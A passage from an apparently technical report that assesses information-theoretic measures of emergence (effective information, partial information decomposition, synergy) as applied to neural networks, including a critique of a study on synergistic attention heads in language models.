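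### Applying the measures to a network

A forward pass, in which a network computes its output from an input, has no noise, so determinism is 1 at the level of neurons. Any gain must therefore come from different activation patterns having the same effect.

We can calculate EI for the made-up layer from the start of this report. At the neuron level, we set the layer to the patterns for the harsh review, the negated compliment and the recipe equally often. At the feature level, we set f to 6 half the time and to 0 the other half. When f = 6, we use the two negative reviews' patterns equally often.

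| Unit | EI from activation patterns | EI from feature values |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.92 bits | 1 bit |
| Mismatched | 0.92 bits | 0.31 bits |

The measure distinguishes the two units. For the mismatched unit, f = 6 sometimes gives an output of 6 and sometimes 3, so grouping the patterns makes a deterministic network look random. For the matched unit, grouping them loses nothing. But the apparent gain of 0.08 bits arises the same way as the gain in the four-state system. If we set f to 6 two-thirds of the time, as the three texts do, the feature also carries 0.92 bits.

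The result also depends on which effect we choose. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly give every input its own activations in every layer. If this is also true of a trained model, and the effect is the next layer's exact activations, each activation pattern has a different effect. EI is then already at its maximum, and grouping patterns can only reduce it. If the effect is instead the model's most likely next word, many patterns share an effect, and grouping them can raise EI. A feature could therefore be causally emergent with respect to the next word but not the next layer.

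In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) applied effective information (EI) to feedforward networks. They defined a layer's EI as the information its output carries about its input when the input is as random as possible, and used it to track how sensitive or degenerate the layer's connections became during training. This measures how strongly one layer's neurons affect the next. Testing for causal emergence would also require the EI of features in the same layer. In 2025, Hoel still described the analysis of deep networks at several levels as a possible application of his theory.

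Activations are continuous, so such a test would require choosing a range and dividing it into states before setting them equally often. In a large layer, setting every neuron independently at random would also create almost only patterns that no text produces, so the resulting EI might reveal little about how the network processes language.

### Information that parts carry jointly

Other researchers look for emergence in synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs differ. If both inputs are random, each alone carries 0 bits of information about the output, but together they carry 1 bit, which is enough to determine it exactly.

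Partial information decomposition, introduced by Williams and Beer in 2010, splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts:

total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source. If two neurons always have the same activation, all the information they carry is redundant. When an output is the XOR of two inputs, the whole bit of information they carry about it is synergistic.

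Shannon's information theory provides only three equations for the four amounts, one for the total information and one for the information each source carries on its own, so researchers must add a definition of redundancy. They have proposed many, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that some of the requirements behind these definitions contradict each other. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' separate amounts.

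Defining redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that two sources separately carry about a target can produce synergy where there seems to be none. Suppose the target is a copy of two independent random bits. Each source carries 1 bit and together they carry 2, so they share no information about the target, and none of it requires combining them. But the smaller of the two separate amounts is 1 bit, so the definition counts 1 bit as redundant. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit must be synergistic. Riedl and Rosas say that this definition may be unsuitable outside a special class of variables, but that it can still serve as an upper bound on redundancy. An overestimate of 1 bit in redundancy raises the synergy estimate by 1 bit too.

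Riedl and Rosas propose that an AI system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. This test makes claims of emergence precise enough to be proved wrong, which most are not. But the test is weak, because even a single XOR gate passes it.

Varley and Hoel connect synergy with causal emergence by showing that redundant information at a fine level can become synergistic at a coarser one while the total amount of information stays the same. For example, an XOR gate is more synergistic than the simpler gates it is built from.

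### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy between the attention heads of language models. They gave each model prompts ranging from grammar correction to comforting a grieving friend, and recorded the size of every head's output while the model wrote 100 tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the pair's next values was persistently synergistic and how much was persistently redundant. They averaged these estimates over pairs to rank the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

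In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern among its experts, blocks that the model activates selectively. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The researchers then tested whether the synergistic heads mattered more:

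- They removed heads one after another and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the probabilities more than removing heads in random order. Removing DeepSeek's experts gave the same result.
- They added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads. Accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell more than when they disturbed random heads. Disturbing the redundant heads did the least damage.
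- They trained a small mathematics model while updating only half its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave better results than updating a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations, and better results than updating the redundant half, by about 5. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice made no significant difference.

The ranking helps predict which heads' removal would harm the model most, but it's less clear that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while random heads are spread throughout the model, so removing synergistic heads may do more damage because of where they are. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations. The measure is also crude, because it reduces each head's output, a long list of numbers, to its overall size and considers only two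 heads at a time. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the overall size misses much of what a head encodes. They also didn't analyse MLP blocks.

Riedl and Rosas cite this work as evidence that the synergistic core is causally necessary for abilities that require integrating information. Rosas is an author of both papers, so the citation isn't independent support. The experimenters removed attention heads, which are ordinary components, so even if the finding holds up, it shows only that the model depends on certain parts, and perhaps on their working together.

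### Synergy and joint dependence

Synergy can't show more than joint dependence, because it compares the whole with parts taken separately. Riedl and Rosas describe a practical test for emergence that measures how well a coarse variable predicts its own future, then subtracts what each part predicts alone. A positive result means the parts do something in combination. Finding an added effect would require comparing the coarse variable with all the parts together. In a forward pass, that comparison always gives zero, because the coarse variable f is a function of the parts h.

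Synergy is also not necessary for the generalisation claim. Neuron 3 has activations of 0, 1 and 3 across the three texts, so it identifies the text by itself and predicts the matched unit's output perfectly. The other two neurons add nothing to that prediction, alone or jointly, yet f still screens off all three neurons. Synergy isn't sufficient either, because neurons can carry synergistic information about an output even when a researcher has named the wrong feature. The standard that Krakauer and colleagues set for emergence, a coarse variable that screens off lower-level detail, is therefore closer to what a claim about features needs.

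Information theory can express that standard without a definition of redundancy or separate interventions for each level. The relevant quantity is how much information the activations add about the output once f is known. If the three texts are equally common, this is 0 bits for the matched unit and 0.67 bits for the mismatched one. On ordinary inputs, the quantity measures only correlation, and in the benchmark of systems with known explanations, information-theoretic metrics did not reliably distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones. Causal evidence still requires experiments that change the carriers while keeping f fixed.
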